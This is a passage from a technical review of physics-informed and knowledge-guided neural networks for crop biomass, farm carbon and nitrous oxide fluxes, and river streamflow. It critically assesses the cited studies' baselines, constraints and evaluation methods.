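| ResNet-18 with the penalty | 1.81 | 1.89 | 1.92 |

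The fairest comparisons are between the same network with and without the penalty. The penalty cut the small network's error by more than half in every treatment, and an LSTM improved by a similar amount. But ResNet-18, a much larger convolutional network, was nearly as accurate as AgriPINN without using the penalty, and it was more accurate on the rainfed plots. The three published designs were therefore weak baselines. LINTUL5 was also a weak baseline because it ran with generic crop settings apart from its growth stages, while the networks had been fine-tuned on field data.

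All the wheat results come from one site and one season. The paper doesn't report which field measurements, if any, the researchers kept out of fine-tuning, so the errors may partly show how well each network fits data it was trained on.

A map of German wheat biomass in 2016 is a better test of new conditions, because the simulated training data ended in 2015. AgriPINN's error across districts was 0.78 tonnes per hectare, compared with 1.00 for LINTUL5 and more than 1.21 for the other networks. However, the reference biomass was estimated by dividing official yield statistics by a harvest index of 0.55, so it is wrong for any district where grain made up a different share of the plant.

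### Were the hidden quantities checked?

According to the abstract, the hidden quantities match independent observations. A chart shows their percentage errors for wheat in the three water treatments, and AgriPINN has the lowest. Agronomists can measure leaf area in the field, but no instrument directly measures a stress factor, and the paper doesn't explain where its reference values for that factor came from. Elsewhere, the paper uses LINTUL5's output as the reference for all four quantities. But the chart also gives errors for LINTUL5, which implies that the reference values came from another source.

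Shi and colleagues also mapped the number of drought days, defined as days when $F_W$ was below 0.6, and found a pattern close to LINTUL5's. AgriPINN learned from LINTUL5 simulations, so the agreement is weak evidence that either map is right. The biomass data alone can't show whether the maps are right, because RUE and $F_W$ affect growth only through their product.

### What the penalty leaves possible

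Shi and colleagues write that the penalty restricts the network to "physically valid trajectories". Whether it does depends first on the penalty's weight, λ, which they chose from values between 0.05 and 1 using the validation data. As with any soft constraint, a low weight can allow violations that improve the fit. At λ = 0.05, predicting that a crop loses 0.2 tonnes per hectare on a day when the equation gives a growth of 0.125 adds only 0.005 to the loss. If that prediction also removes an error of 0.1 tonnes on a noisy measurement, which lowers the loss by 0.01, the total loss still falls.

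The paper reports neither the chosen λ nor the size of the remaining residuals. It evaluates only accuracy, so readers can't tell how closely the trained network follows the growth equation.

A large λ causes a different problem when the equation leaves something out. Suppose a wet, sunny field is short of nitrogen and grows 12.5 grams in a day instead of 25. The equation has a factor for water but none for nitrogen. The network could match the lower growth by reducing RUE, which would be close to the truth, or by setting the water-stress factor $F_W$ to 0.5, and the loss doesn't favour either. If it changed $F_W$, the map would show drought stress, and a farmer who trusted it might irrigate wet soil. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the model on nutrient shortages or pests, and that it may inherit LINTUL5's mistakes.

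Biomass can also fall naturally, for example when ripening wheat sheds its leaves. None of the four factors can be negative, so the equation cannot represent this loss, and a strong penalty would push the network away from a correct prediction.

The researchers also present a theorem meant to limit the error in new conditions, provided the network fits its training data and keeps the residual small. But a small residual doesn't guarantee a small error. For example, a severe drought might reduce the true stress factor to 0.4 while a network trained mostly on wetter years outputs 0.9. On the example day, the network would predict 22.5 grams of growth instead of 10, and the equation would still hold exactly because the hidden quantities are wrong in the same way as the biomass.

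### Calculating the loss of yield from the equation

Another option is to compute the output with the equation. *Exploring Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Crop Yield Loss Forecasting* (Miranda, Charfuelan and Dengel, 2025) does this with a formula from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. In this formula, the percentage of yield lost equals the percentage shortfall in water use times a sensitivity factor. If a crop uses 20% less water than it could and the factor is 0.8, it loses 16% of its yield.

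The LSTM reads satellite images and weather data and outputs the water use and the sensitivity. The program then calculates the yield loss from these outputs, so it always obeys the formula. A soft penalty discourages water use below zero or above a simulated maximum. As printed, the penalty also pulls water use towards the maximum within that range, so weighting it heavily would hide droughts.

On 54 yield maps of Swiss cereal fields, this network explained 77% of the variation in yield loss. A plain LSTM explained 75%, and a Transformer, which compares all time steps with one another, explained 78%. The equation made almost no difference to accuracy, but it added an estimate of water use through the season, which Miranda and colleagues compared only with simulations.

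### Noise, few years and a new site

A penalty is only one way to combine the two kinds of model. *Deep Learning Meets Process-Based Models* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2025), a review by the team that developed AgriPINN, compared four models of crop biomass at three German sites: SIMPLACE, an LSTM, an LSTM with SIMPLACE's equations in its loss, and a hybrid in which an LSTM adjusts SIMPLACE's parameters. The models trained on data from years up to 1999 and predicted the following 20 years.

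When the researchers added random noise, both combined models beat SIMPLACE and the plain LSTM, and the hybrid did best. When they trained on only seven, three or one of the years, the LSTM with the equations in its loss beat the hybrid, and both were about as good as SIMPLACE and better than the plain LSTM. Both combined models also remained accurate at a site left out of training.

The change in order is plausible, since a penalty supplies information on days without data, but the evidence is weak. The review presents most of the results as charts and calls the experiment illustrative. It doesn't give the source of the biomass records, and it describes the noise as affecting the biomass in one passage and the weather in another. The three sites are all in one country, so the experiment is only a mild test of prediction at a new location.

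### Training on canopies that could exist

Process knowledge can also go into the training examples. *Integrating a crop growth model and radiative transfer model to improve estimation* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) estimates wheat traits such as leaf area and leaf water from the light a canopy reflects. Very different canopies can reflect nearly the same light, so a network needs more than the reflected light to tell them apart.

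The researchers ran the crop model APSIM for 2,160 Australian wheat seasons and sampled the simulated canopy every two weeks, which gave 25,201 canopies. A second model, PROSAIL, calculated the light each would reflect. For comparison, they made a second dataset by shuffling the trait values, so a full-grown canopy might have the leaf water of a dying one. They trained the same kind of network on each dataset.

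In simulation, training on realistic combinations of traits reduced the relative error for a camera with five colour bands from 12% to 3% for leaf area and from 50% to 8% for leaf water. But each network was tested on canopies from its own dataset, and traits that vary together are easier to predict.

On real drone images of 84 plots in Queensland, taken on three dates, the error for leaf water fell from 0.0060 to 0.0028 grams per square centimetre. The error for leaf area index rose from 0.36 to 0.54, because the network trained on realistic canopies increasingly overestimated dense ones. Chen and colleagues think that APSIM may not describe real wheat growth well enough. A later abstract, *Integrating crop modelling and machine learning for non-destructive estimation of crop traits* by Chen, Hu and colleagues, reports that training on constrained data worked better, particularly on drone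 images, but the 2022 leaf area results don't support such a general claim.

The network predicted leaf water well, but it inferred it from other traits because the five-band camera barely detects water in leaves. In the simulated canopies used for training, leaf water depended only on the growth stage and the share of dead leaves. The training data therefore had no examples of green leaves drying out in a drought, when a grower would most want to know their water content.

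*From drones to satellites* (2024), from the same group, describes a neural network that estimates wheat biomass, with biophysical knowledge built into both its training data and its learning process. Its average error was about 7% on more than 250,000 simulated scenarios. On field data, the error was 12–19% for single plots and 20–26% for whole trials.

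## Farm carbon and nitrogen predictions that start from simulated fields

Pre-training on simulations improved the lake models more than the penalties did. It matters even more for predicting farm greenhouse gases, because researchers have very few measurements of them. Since 2022, a group led from the University of Minnesota has trained neural networks on millions of simulated days from crop fields, then fine-tuned them on the available measurements.

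### What enters and leaves a field

Crops take up carbon dioxide through photosynthesis, and the total uptake is the gross primary production (GPP). The plants release part of this carbon through their own respiration, Ra. Soil microbes release more as they decompose dead roots, leaves and older organic matter, which gives the soil respiration, Rh. The net ecosystem exchange (NEE) is the balance, which is positive when the field loses carbon to the air:

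$$\text{NEE} = R_a + R_h - \text{GPP}$$

In the earlier carbon example, NEE is 5 + 3 − 10 = −2, so the field gains 2 units of carbon that day. The harvest later removes carbon in the grain, and the rest of the gain stays in the soil. If a field takes up a net 500 grams of carbon per square metre in a year and the harvest removes 450, the soil gains 50 grams. A model that underestimates the net uptake by 10% would predict no soil gain, which matters to programmes that pay farmers for storing carbon.

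Soils also emit nitrous oxide, which microbes produce from nitrogen when oxygen runs short. It warms the climate 273 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide over 100 years. Much of it escapes in short bursts in the weeks after a farmer spreads fertiliser, so occasional measurements can easily miss them.

Flux towers use air movements above a field to measure its net exchange of carbon dioxide. Each tower covers only a few square kilometres, and most are in North America and Europe (Rozanov, Renganathan and Kumar, 2026, *Task Aware Modulation using Representation Learning for Upsaling of Terrestrial Carbon Fluxes*). Towers don't measure photosynthesis and respiration separately, so researchers must infer them from the net exchange. *Constrained Carbon Partitioning* (2026) does this with a neural network constrained by biological rules. Soil carbon is also hard to measure, because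 it varies so much within a field that sampling errors can reach 50%.

### Nitrous oxide from six chambers

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) had nitrous oxide measurements from just six indoor chambers for *KGML-ag*. Each chamber held two square metres of soil from the same Minnesota farm and was planted with maize, but the chambers were watered differently. The measurements covered parts of April to July in 2016, 2017 and 2018.

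The pre-training data came from *ecosys*, a detailed process-based model of carbon, water and nutrients in crops and soil. The simulations covered 99 counties in Iowa, Illinois and Indiana at 20 fertiliser rates, which gave about 4.3 million days of data. The data for each day included the nitrous oxide emission and 76 other variables, such as soil temperature and nitrate.

A network that received all 76 variables as inputs reproduced the simulated emissions almost perfectly, but no farm measures that many. The chamber data covered four of them: carbon dioxide emission, nitrate, ammonium and soil water. The network was therefore split into two modules that follow the order of the processes. The first predicts these four variables from the weather, soil, fertiliser and the variables' starting values. The second uses those predictions and the original inputs to predict nitrous oxide. Both modules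 are gated recurrent units (GRUs), like the network in the grapevine hybrid.

After pre-training, they fine-tuned the network on five chambers and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until each chamber had been the test chamber once. To enlarge the small dataset, they made 1,000 variants of each day by averaging a random 16 of its 24 hours. The table shows the squared correlation between predictions and measurements (1 is perfect) and the RMSE in milligrams of nitrogen per square metre per day.

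| Model | Squared correlation | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) | 0.61–0.63 | 5.07–5.17 |
| Plain GRU | 0.78 | 4.00 |
| Pre-trained GRU | 0.80 | 3.77 |
| Pre-trained, modules in process order | 0.81 | 3.60 |
| The same, without the 1,000 variants | 0.80 | 3.73 |
| The same, with starting values set to zero | 0.48 | 6.27 |

Pre-training reduced the error by 0.23, and the ordered modules reduced it by another 0.17. The full model had a lower error than the plain GRU in only three of the six chambers, and most of its advantage came from one of them. During the emission peak, its RMSE was 1.19 lower than the plain GRU's.

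These scores don't reflect the plain GRU's clearest mistake, because it fell on days without measurements. The model predicted bursts of nitrous oxide before about 25 April, a week or more before the researchers spread any fertiliser. The decision trees and a simple neural network without memory predicted erratic peaks on almost every day with missing data. The pre-trained model's predictions stayed close to zero in late April because the simulations had included those weeks. The researchers assumed that the true emissions were also near zero, which is reasonable for unfertilised soil, but they couldn't check this.

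Fine-tuning can also erase some pre-trained knowledge. A second version of the model had a separate module for each of the four soil variables. It predicted soil water much better (squared correlation of 0.84 compared with 0.33) but nitrous oxide slightly worse, and its predictions were erratic on the unmeasured days in April. The researchers concluded that it had fitted the measurements too closely and lost part of what it had learned from the simulations.

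Liu and colleagues did not impose a nitrogen budget. Nitrogen leaves a field as several gases and in drainage water, and it also moves between plants, microbes and the soil. Nobody had measured most of these amounts, so a penalty for breaking the budget would have depended mostly on unknown amounts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions can still violate conservation of mass, and suggest that a future version could use an inequality that limits the imbalance among the known terms.

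### Training a carbon model in five steps

The carbon budget is easier to balance because it has fewer terms. In *Knowledge-guided machine learning can improve carbon cycle quantification in agroecosystems*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built a neural network for maize and soybean fields in the US Midwest. They generated 10,335 *ecosys* simulations across 293 counties, with randomly chosen soils, planting dates and crop rotations.

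The network again follows the order of the processes. A shared module reads the weather, soil properties, crop type and GPP, which comes from satellite data for most fields. Its output feeds a module for plant respiration and another for yield. The program subtracts plant respiration and yield from the year's GPP to get the crop residue, the dead material left in the field. It passes this amount to the soil respiration module on day 300 of the year, around harvest time. A final module uses both kinds of respiration to predict the net exchange.

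The researchers trained these modules in five steps:

1. They pre-trained the shared, yield and plant respiration modules on the simulations. Training started with the examples that the network could already predict fairly well and gradually added harder ones.
2. They froze the shared and yield modules, meaning that their weights could not change, and trained the two respiration modules and the net exchange module together on the simulations. The loss now included penalties for breaking the carbon budget and for predicting less soil respiration on soils with more carbon.
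3. They fine-tuned the yield and shared modules on official maize and soybean yields from 320 counties. The shared module learned at a fifth of the normal speed.
4. They trained the respiration and net exchange modules on the simulations again.
5. They fine-tuned these three modules on measurements from 11 flux towers in crop fields, at reduced speed.

Step 4 is a rehearsal step that keeps the respiration modules' predictions from drifting. These modules take the shared module's output as input, and step 3 changes that output, so their predictions would otherwise change even though their own weights had stayed the same. The researchers also mixed simulated data into the real data in steps 3 and 5. Skipping step 2 and starting the respiration and net exchange training at step 4 made the errors in the annual totals about a fifth larger, even when step 4 was longer.

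The network predicts the yield of a single field, but the official yields used in step 3 are county averages. The researchers therefore picked 300 points in each county, ran the network on a random 200 of them at each pass and compared the average prediction with the county's yield. A network could fit such averages by predicting the same middling yield for every field. To prevent this, the loss penalised yields that fell when GPP or soil carbon rose. It also penalised yields below zero or above half of the year's GPP.

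In step 5, the towers provided only total respiration. The researchers attributed all of it to the soil before planting and after harvest, when the fields are bare. During the growing season, the training data constrain only the sum of plant and soil respiration.

### A budget with a 1% tolerance

The study's supplement, *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning can improve C cycle quantification in agroecosystems*, gives the budget penalty. Written with respiration as a positive number, the penalty for one day is

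$$\max\big(0,\ |\text{GPP}-\hat{R}_a-\hat{R}_h+\widehat{\text{NEE}}|-0.01\,(\hat{R}_a+\hat{R}_h)\big),$$

where the hats mark predictions. The program averages this over all days and fields.

For example, suppose GPP is 10 and the network predicts a plant respiration of 4.75, a soil respiration of 2.85 and a net exchange of −1.9. Total respiration minus GPP is −2.4, so the predicted net exchange is off by 0.5. The tolerance is 1% of total respiration, or 0.076, which leaves a penalty of 0.424. Training can reduce the penalty by changing any of the three predictions.

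This is a soft constraint, so the budget isn't guaranteed to close. The order of the modules doesn't guarantee it either, because the last module predicts the net exchange as a separate output. The designers could have closed the budget exactly by calculating the net exchange as the sum of the two kinds of respiration minus GPP.

Pre-training alone significantly reduced the measured mismatch in the budget, since the simulated examples all obeyed it, and the ordered modules and penalties brought the mismatch close to zero. But predictions can be wrong even when the budget closes. If predicted plant respiration is 1 unit too high and soil respiration 1 unit too low, the sum is still correct, but the prediction for the soil's carbon is wrong.

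The crop residue calculation has a hard rule that sets negative residue to zero. If the year's GPP is 1,000 grams, plant respiration 600 and yield 450, the plants have used 50 grams more than they took up. The rule hides this shortfall but leaves the respiration and yield predictions unchanged.

Rozanov and colleagues also put the carbon budget into the loss, for a network that covers forests, grasslands and farms worldwide. After training, they set negative predictions of photosynthesis (GPP) and respiration to zero, which can break a balanced budget. For example, a respiration of −0.3 minus a GPP of 0.2 equals a predicted net exchange of −0.5. When respiration is set to 0, the net exchange should become −0.2, but it stays at −0.5.

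### Accuracy, and an input that contains the answer

Liu and colleagues report that, in 210 counties left out of training, the 2024 model reached an R² of 0.91 for maize yield and 0.88 for soybean. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The *ecosys* model had scored 0.49 and 0.42 in an earlier study of three states.

A plain GRU with the same inputs predicted yields poorly when trained on few counties, but came close to the full model when trained on several hundred. The full model predicted yields better than both the plain GRU and *ecosys* in 2002, 2003 and 2012, which the researchers had left out of training because yields in those years were exceptionally high or low.

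At the flux towers, the full model reached an R² of 0.94 for daily respiration and 0.96 for net exchange on two years of data per tower that it hadn't trained on. These scores may be slightly too high, because those years are listed as validation data in the methods section, and the training procedure used validation data to choose the best version of each module.

The GPP input is a bigger problem. At the towers, the researchers calculated it from measured respiration and net exchange, the two quantities the network had to predict. Suppose respiration is 8 units and the field gains 2. The network receives a GPP of 10. If it estimates respiration at 7.5, it can get a net gain of 2.5 by subtraction, without learning anything about photosynthesis. This explains why the network had an average R² of 0.91 for net exchange at unfamiliar towers before it had trained on any tower data. Training on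 one tower raised it to 0.93.

The plain network received the same input, so the comparison is still fair. But a field without a tower has only satellite estimates of GPP, and any error in them carries over to the predicted net exchange. The tower scores are therefore weak evidence of how accurate the researchers' maps of the whole Midwest are.

Rozanov and colleagues predicted GPP instead of using it as an input. Their errors at 164 held-out towers were 8% to 9.6% lower than those of FLUXCOM-X-BASE, a leading global dataset, but their average R² for net exchange was only 0.23. Their test covers many more kinds of vegetation, so the use of GPP as an input doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.23 and 0.91.

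### Which ingredients helped

Liu and colleagues trained 16 versions of the model, with and without each of four components: the GPP input, pre-training, the ordered modules, and the penalties together with the stepwise training. The GPP input and pre-training improved accuracy the most. Pre-training mattered more when the network had few real measurements, and GPP mattered more when it had many.

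The ordered modules and penalties added little to overall accuracy, partly because the scores were already high. They improved the net exchange predictions mainly in winter and summer. In winter, for instance, nearly all the respiration must come from the soil, but a network without the modules and penalties isn't given that information.

Speed is another reason to train a network on a simulator's output. The researchers estimate that *ecosys* would need 5.9 years on 1,000 processors to cover 21 years of Midwestern fields, while the network needed 1.6 days on one graphics card.

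### Adjusting the network to each state

The 2024 model uses the same weights everywhere. Zeng, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fine-Tuning-Based Site Calibration for Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, trained it on data from Iowa, Illinois and Indiana together, then fine-tuned a copy for each state. Their loss penalizes a state's weights more the further they move from the shared ones, so a state with little data stays close to the shared model.

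This reduced the mean squared error by 17.0% in Iowa, 31.2% in Illinois and 43.6% in Indiana compared with training a separate network from scratch for each state. The reductions in RMSE are about 9%, 17% and 25%. Iowa has the most data and gained the least, as one would expect. The paper doesn't report results for the shared model without fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from fine-tuning to each state and how much from training on all three.

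Networks trained on one state did worse in the others, and the largest errors came from training in Iowa and testing in Indiana. The Midwest maps may also be less accurate outside these three states, because the simulations covered no others.

The fine-tuning keeps the budget penalty, and the paper's discussion says the fine-tuned models remain physically consistent. But its conclusion leaves measuring this to future work, including counting broken budgets and negative values before and after fine-tuning.

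### Six networks and two simulators

Liu and colleagues pre-trained only on *ecosys* simulations and suggested that others compare simulators. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did so in *AgroFlux*, using a benchmark that also includes DayCent, a model the US government uses for its inventory of farm emissions. They simulated 2,562 Midwestern sites with DayCent, each under 42 combinations of fertiliser and crop rotation. The measurements came from the 11 towers and six chambers used in the earlier studies.

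They tested six networks and two ways of using the simulations. One was ordinary pre-training and fine-tuning. The other, adversarial training, adds a second network that is trained to classify each record as simulated or measured from the first network's internal values. The first network is trained both to predict accurately and to make that classification fail, which pushes it towards patterns that simulated and measured fields share.

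The table shows the R² for net carbon dioxide exchange at towers left out of training. TCN is a convolutional network for time series, EA-LSTM is an LSTM variant, and the last three models are types of Transformer. A negative R² means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

| Network | No simulations | Pre-trained on DayCent | Pre-trained on ecosys | Adversarial, ecosys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
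| LSTM | 0.339 | 0.648 | 0.089 | 0.647 |
| EA-LSTM | 0.041 | 0.351 | −0.439 | 0.404 |
| TCN | 0.341 | 0.538 | 0.408 | 0.422 |
| Transformer | 0.535 | 0.424 | 0.406 | 0.385 |
| iTransformer | 0.563 | 0.486 | 0.128 | 0.476 |
| Pyraformer | 0.539 | 0.536 | 0.038 | 0.364 |

Pre-training did not consistently improve the carbon predictions, although the paper says it did. Pre-training on DayCent helped three of the six networks, and pre-training on *ecosys* made five of them worse. The LSTM improved greatly with DayCent but lost most of its skill with *ecosys*. Adversarial training restored the lost skill, which suggests that the LSTM had learned features specific to *ecosys* fields.

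These networks had to predict GPP instead of receiving it as input. Their best score at unfamiliar towers, 0.666 for an LSTM with adversarial training on DayCent, is far below the 0.91 from the 2024 study, which used the same 11 towers. The networks and test splits differ, but the gap supports the suspicion that the GPP input made the 2024 test much easier.

For nitrous oxide, Cheng and colleagues ran a harder test than the 2022 study by training on two seasons and predicting the third. Without simulations, the best network was the standard Transformer, with an R² of 0.433. Pre-training on *ecosys* lowered its R² to −0.230 but raised the Pyraformer's from 0.243 to 0.661. The simulations therefore helped most with nitrous oxide, the gas with the fewest measurements, but only for some networks.

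The Pyraformer scored 0.883 without any simulations when tested on a chamber it hadn't been trained on. All six chambers shared the same soil and seasons, so a network could learn most of what it needed from the other chambers. The plain LSTM scored about zero on this test, whereas the plain GRU of Liu and colleagues had a squared correlation of 0.78 on the same chambers. The two results aren't directly comparable, because squared correlation ignores constant errors and the GRU had 1,000 variants of each day to train on. But they suggest that the LSTM was a weak baseline, which makes its large gains from pre-training less impressive.

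### A graph network trained on 47 countries

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *KG-FGNN*, went furthest in replacing measurements with simulations. They simulated winter wheat with the crop model DSSAT under 224 real fertiliser plans, using weather and soils from 47 countries, and obtained more than a million emission values. Their network predicts carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide emissions at nine time points, from 7 days before fertilising to 26 days after.

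The model is a graph network, which passes information between connected points. Here the points are ten inputs, such as rainfall, soil acidity and fertiliser amount, rather than fields. Every input is connected to every other, and training sets the strength of each connection.

On simulated data, the network's RMSE was 28% lower than the next best method's for carbon dioxide and 31% lower for nitrous oxide. These scores measure how well it copies DSSAT. The only comparison with real emissions covered three fertiliser plans on one British farm, where the network followed the rises and falls but often missed the actual values. The researchers present this as evidence that it captures trends, but three plans on one farm can't show whether it works in the other 46 countries.

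### What fine-tuning removes and what it leaves

A network that copies a simulator also copies its mistakes. The *AgroFlux* results give some indication of how many measurements it takes to correct them. When Cheng and colleagues tested six networks on later years at the towers used for fine-tuning, the choice of simulator hardly mattered for four of them. One of the four, the LSTM, had an R² of 0.727 after pre-training on either simulator. At unfamiliar towers, its R² was 0.648 with one simulator and 0.089 with the other. Fine-tuning had apparently corrected the simulator's errors only where there were measurements.

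More data from the same towers might not help. Suppose, for example, that soil respiration is really 1 + 0.05C, where C is the soil's carbon content in grams per kilogram, but the simulator uses 0.1C. Both formulas give 2 for a soil with 20 grams of carbon per kilogram, so data from even a thousand towers on such soils would not correct the network. It would still predict 4 instead of 3 for a soil with 40 grams, and a single tower there would reveal the error.

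On Lake Mendota, fine-tuning on a few measurements largely made up for pre-training the network with Florida weather. But the researchers tested the network on the same lake where they had fine-tuned it, whereas farm models have to work on fields that nobody has measured.

Liu and colleagues designed the last training step to preserve some of what their network had learned from *ecosys*. They varied one input at a time and recorded how the predicted respiration changed. According to the supplement, the loss penalised any response curve whose correlation with the curve before fine-tuning fell below 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the input. Correlation measures a curve's shape, not its steepness, so the tower data could strengthen or weaken a response but could hardly reverse it, even if the simulator had the direction wrong.

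This affects the study's map of soil carbon, which shows losses in the north of the Midwest, where soils are rich in carbon, and gains in the south. The researchers attribute the losses partly to higher soil respiration on carbon-rich soils. The second and fourth training steps required soil respiration to rise with soil carbon, so the pattern partly results from this rule. The rule is sensible, since microbes in carbon-rich soils have more to decompose, but the size of the response depends on the simulator and 11 towers, none of them in the south.

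The researchers also compared their estimates with repeated soil samples from 18 sites, and at most of them the estimates were within the observed range. However, the samples came from plots about 10 metres wide, while the network's inputs describe areas 250 metres wide. The inputs also don't include tillage or fertiliser, which many of the 18 experiments were set up to compare.

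## River models that break the water balance or misjudge warming

Rivers also have a water budget, and gauges measure two of its terms, rain and streamflow, every day. LSTMs now predict streamflow more accurately than process-based models do, but some of them predict water that no rain supplied, and many wrongly predict how a warmer climate affects a river. Hydrologists have built the water budget into the network's structure so that the budget always balances. Predicting the effect of warming correctly requires another rule, about evaporation.

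### Where the rain goes

A catchment is the area that drains to one point on a river. The precipitation that falls on it leaves through the river, returns to the air or stays in the ground and the snow:

$$P = Q + E + \Delta S$$

P is rain and snow and Q is streamflow. E is evapotranspiration, which is the evaporation from soil, water and wet leaves plus the water that plants release through their leaf pores. ΔS is the change in the water stored as snow, soil moisture and groundwater. If 1,000 mm falls in a year, the river carries 400 mm and 570 mm returns to the air, then storage has risen by 30 mm. (The simple version leaves out groundwater that crosses the catchment's boundary and water that people pump out.)

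Over decades the change in storage is small, so streamflow is roughly precipitation minus evapotranspiration. A simple test of any river model is to warm the air and keep precipitation the same. Evapotranspiration should rise and streamflow should fall, except in rivers fed by glaciers, for as long as the ice lasts.

### Accurate without a budget

The flow on a given day depends on months of earlier rain and snow, so a network with memory, such as an LSTM, suits the task. An LSTM can also train on hundreds of catchments together and learn how soils, slopes and climates change the response. In *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, Wi and Steinschneider (2024) trained an LSTM on 141 catchments around the Great Lakes and applied it to 71 others. They scored it with the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines correlation, bias and variability and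 is 1 for a perfect match. The LSTM and two variants had median scores above 0.71 in the new catchments, while three process-based models that took their parameters from a nearby catchment scored between 0.54 and 0.58. In about a fifth of the new catchments, the networks also beat process-based models calibrated on that catchment's own records.

Some hydrologists see little need to add physics to a model this good. LSTMs trained only on streamflow develop memory cells that track soil moisture and snowpack, so they seem to learn the important water stores by themselves. They also seem to handle extremes better than expected. According to its abstract, *Deep learning rainfall-runoff predictions of extreme events* (2022) found that LSTMs stayed relatively accurate on extreme events left out of training, compared with a conceptual model and the US National Water Model. This is consistent with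 the ceiling on LSTM predictions described earlier, because a flood that is rare for one river can still lie well below the ceiling of a network trained on many rivers.

An accurate network may still not have learned the water budget. In *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships*, Yokoo, Ishida and colleagues (2021) trained an LSTM on rain, snow and temperature for the Ishikari River in northern Japan. It had a good Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.80 on held-out years. When they set the precipitation to zero, the network still predicted a spring flood, with a peak of 558 cubic metres per second, about half the normal level. Groundwater can keep a river flowing for a while without rain, but a snowmelt flood needs snow. The network had learned that the river rises when the air warms in spring.

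Next they gave it the same precipitation every day from mid-October to mid-March. At 3 mm a day, close to the real average, the predicted spring peak was about right. When they raised the amount to 4 mm, the peak fell by 55 cubic metres per second. Over the whole year, the predicted flow rose by only 17–39% of the volume of precipitation added, whereas the real river carried about 87% of the precipitation on its catchment.

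The experiment covers one river and a network trained on that river alone. Networks trained this way do badly on extremes. A year without precipitation is also far outside the training data, so a strange prediction there isn't surprising. But 4 mm a day is within the range of real winters, and the network got the direction wrong there too.

### Memory cells that hold water

Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, redesigned the LSTM so that each memory cell holds an amount of water. They split the inputs into the quantity to conserve, here precipitation, and everything else, such as temperature and wind. The other inputs can only influence the gates, which decide where the water goes. Each day the network computes

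$$m_t = R_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,x_t, \qquad c_t = (1-o_t)\odot m_t, \qquad h_t = o_t\odot m_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is the day's precipitation, $c_{t-1}$ is the water in the cells from the day before, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The input gate $i_t$ divides the precipitation among the cells, and its entries add up to 1. The matrix $R_t$ moves water between cells, and each of its columns adds up to 1, so what leaves one cell arrives in another. The output gate $o_t$ sets the fraction of each cell's water that flows out as $h_t$, and the rest stays.

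Suppose two cells hold 30 and 10 mm of water, and 20 mm of rain falls in a day. The matrix moves a tenth of the first cell's water into the second, which leaves 27 and 13 mm. The input gate sends 15 mm of rain to the first cell and 5 mm to the second, so they now hold 42 and 18 mm. If the output gate releases 10% of the first and 50% of the second, 4.2 and 9 mm flow out, and 37.8 and 9 mm stay. The outflow and the remaining water add up to 60 mm, which equals the initial 40 mm plus the rain.

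Hoedt and colleagues proved that, whatever the weights, the water in the cells on any day equals the starting amount plus all the precipitation minus all the outflow up to then. The design also removes the fixed ceiling of the ordinary LSTM, because the outflow is a share of the water present and grows with the storm. However, it needs more computation than an ordinary LSTM. Doubling the number of cells multiplies the largest part of the work by eight instead of four.

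In a test on addition, the mass-conserving network had much lower error than the LSTM outside the training range. Both networks learned to add two marked numbers from a list of 100, each between 0 and 0.5. On lists like these, the mean squared error was 0.004 for the mass-conserving network and 0.008 for the LSTM. When the numbers could be up to ten times larger, the errors were 0.8 for the mass-conserving network and 21.4 for the LSTM. When the networks had to add 20 numbers instead of two, the errors were 0.6 and 9.5. Addition is an ideal task for a network that conserves totals, and modeling rivers is harder.

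One reason is that much of the rain never reaches the gauge. A network that conserves water has to account for this loss, usually by leaving the outflow of one cell, which hydrologists call the trash cell, out of the streamflow total. The trash cell represents evapotranspiration and any other loss, and there is no set limit on how much of the water the network can send there.

### When an exact balance costs accuracy

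The evidence is mixed on whether conserving mass makes networks more accurate. Hoedt and colleagues report that their mass-conserving network beat the previous best result for predicting peak flows on a large benchmark. *Deep learning rainfall-runoff predictions of extreme events* found that adding the mass balance reduced skill during extreme events. In the Great Lakes, Wi and Steinschneider found that the ordinary LSTM had a better Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency and predicted low flows better, while the mass-conserving networks had the smallest bias in high flows.

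The studies may disagree partly because they define peaks differently. Wi and Steinschneider measured the bias in the highest 2% of flows, which is about seven days a year. The extremes study looked at events with long return periods, which may occur only once in many years.

Errors in the rain data better explain the lost skill. Suppose 100 mm falls on a catchment in one storm, but the rain gauges stand outside the heaviest part and record 60 mm. The river then carries 70 mm. A strict model can release at most the recorded 60 mm plus whatever it has in store, so it will probably underestimate the flood. An ordinary LSTM doesn't have to balance the water, so if gauges tend to miss rain in storms of this kind, it can learn to predict more flow than the record seems to allow. Gauge errors partly cancel out over a year but not within a single storm, so the constraint should reduce skill most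 during extremes.

Precipitation errors that don't cancel out can make a mass-conserving network's evapotranspiration wrong even when its streamflow is right. Suppose a catchment receives 1,000 mm a year, of which 550 mm evaporates and 450 mm reaches the river, but the gauges miss some of the snow and record only 900 mm. To match the river, the network has to send 450 mm to the trash cell, so its budget closes but its evapotranspiration is 100 mm too low. If the gauges record too much, the surplus goes to the trash cell and the evapotranspiration is too high. In some mountain basins of the American West, recorded streamflow exceeds recorded precipitation, probably because of melting ice, missed snow or both. A model that must balance those records can't reproduce the flow for long.

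The Great Lakes results suggest that not having to conserve water explains little of the LSTMs' lead over process-based models. Both mass-conserving networks there scored close to the ordinary LSTM and far above the process-based models, which have to close the same water balance with the same rain data. Learning from many catchments at once is the obvious candidate for the main cause of the lead.

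### Fifteen California rivers in a warmer climate

Nobody has measurements from a future climate, so Wi and Steinschneider check whether a model responds plausibly when they change its inputs. In their first experiment of this kind, published in 2022, they trained an LSTM on 15 watersheds that drain into California's Central Valley. Then they raised all temperatures by 1 to 4 °C and left precipitation unchanged.

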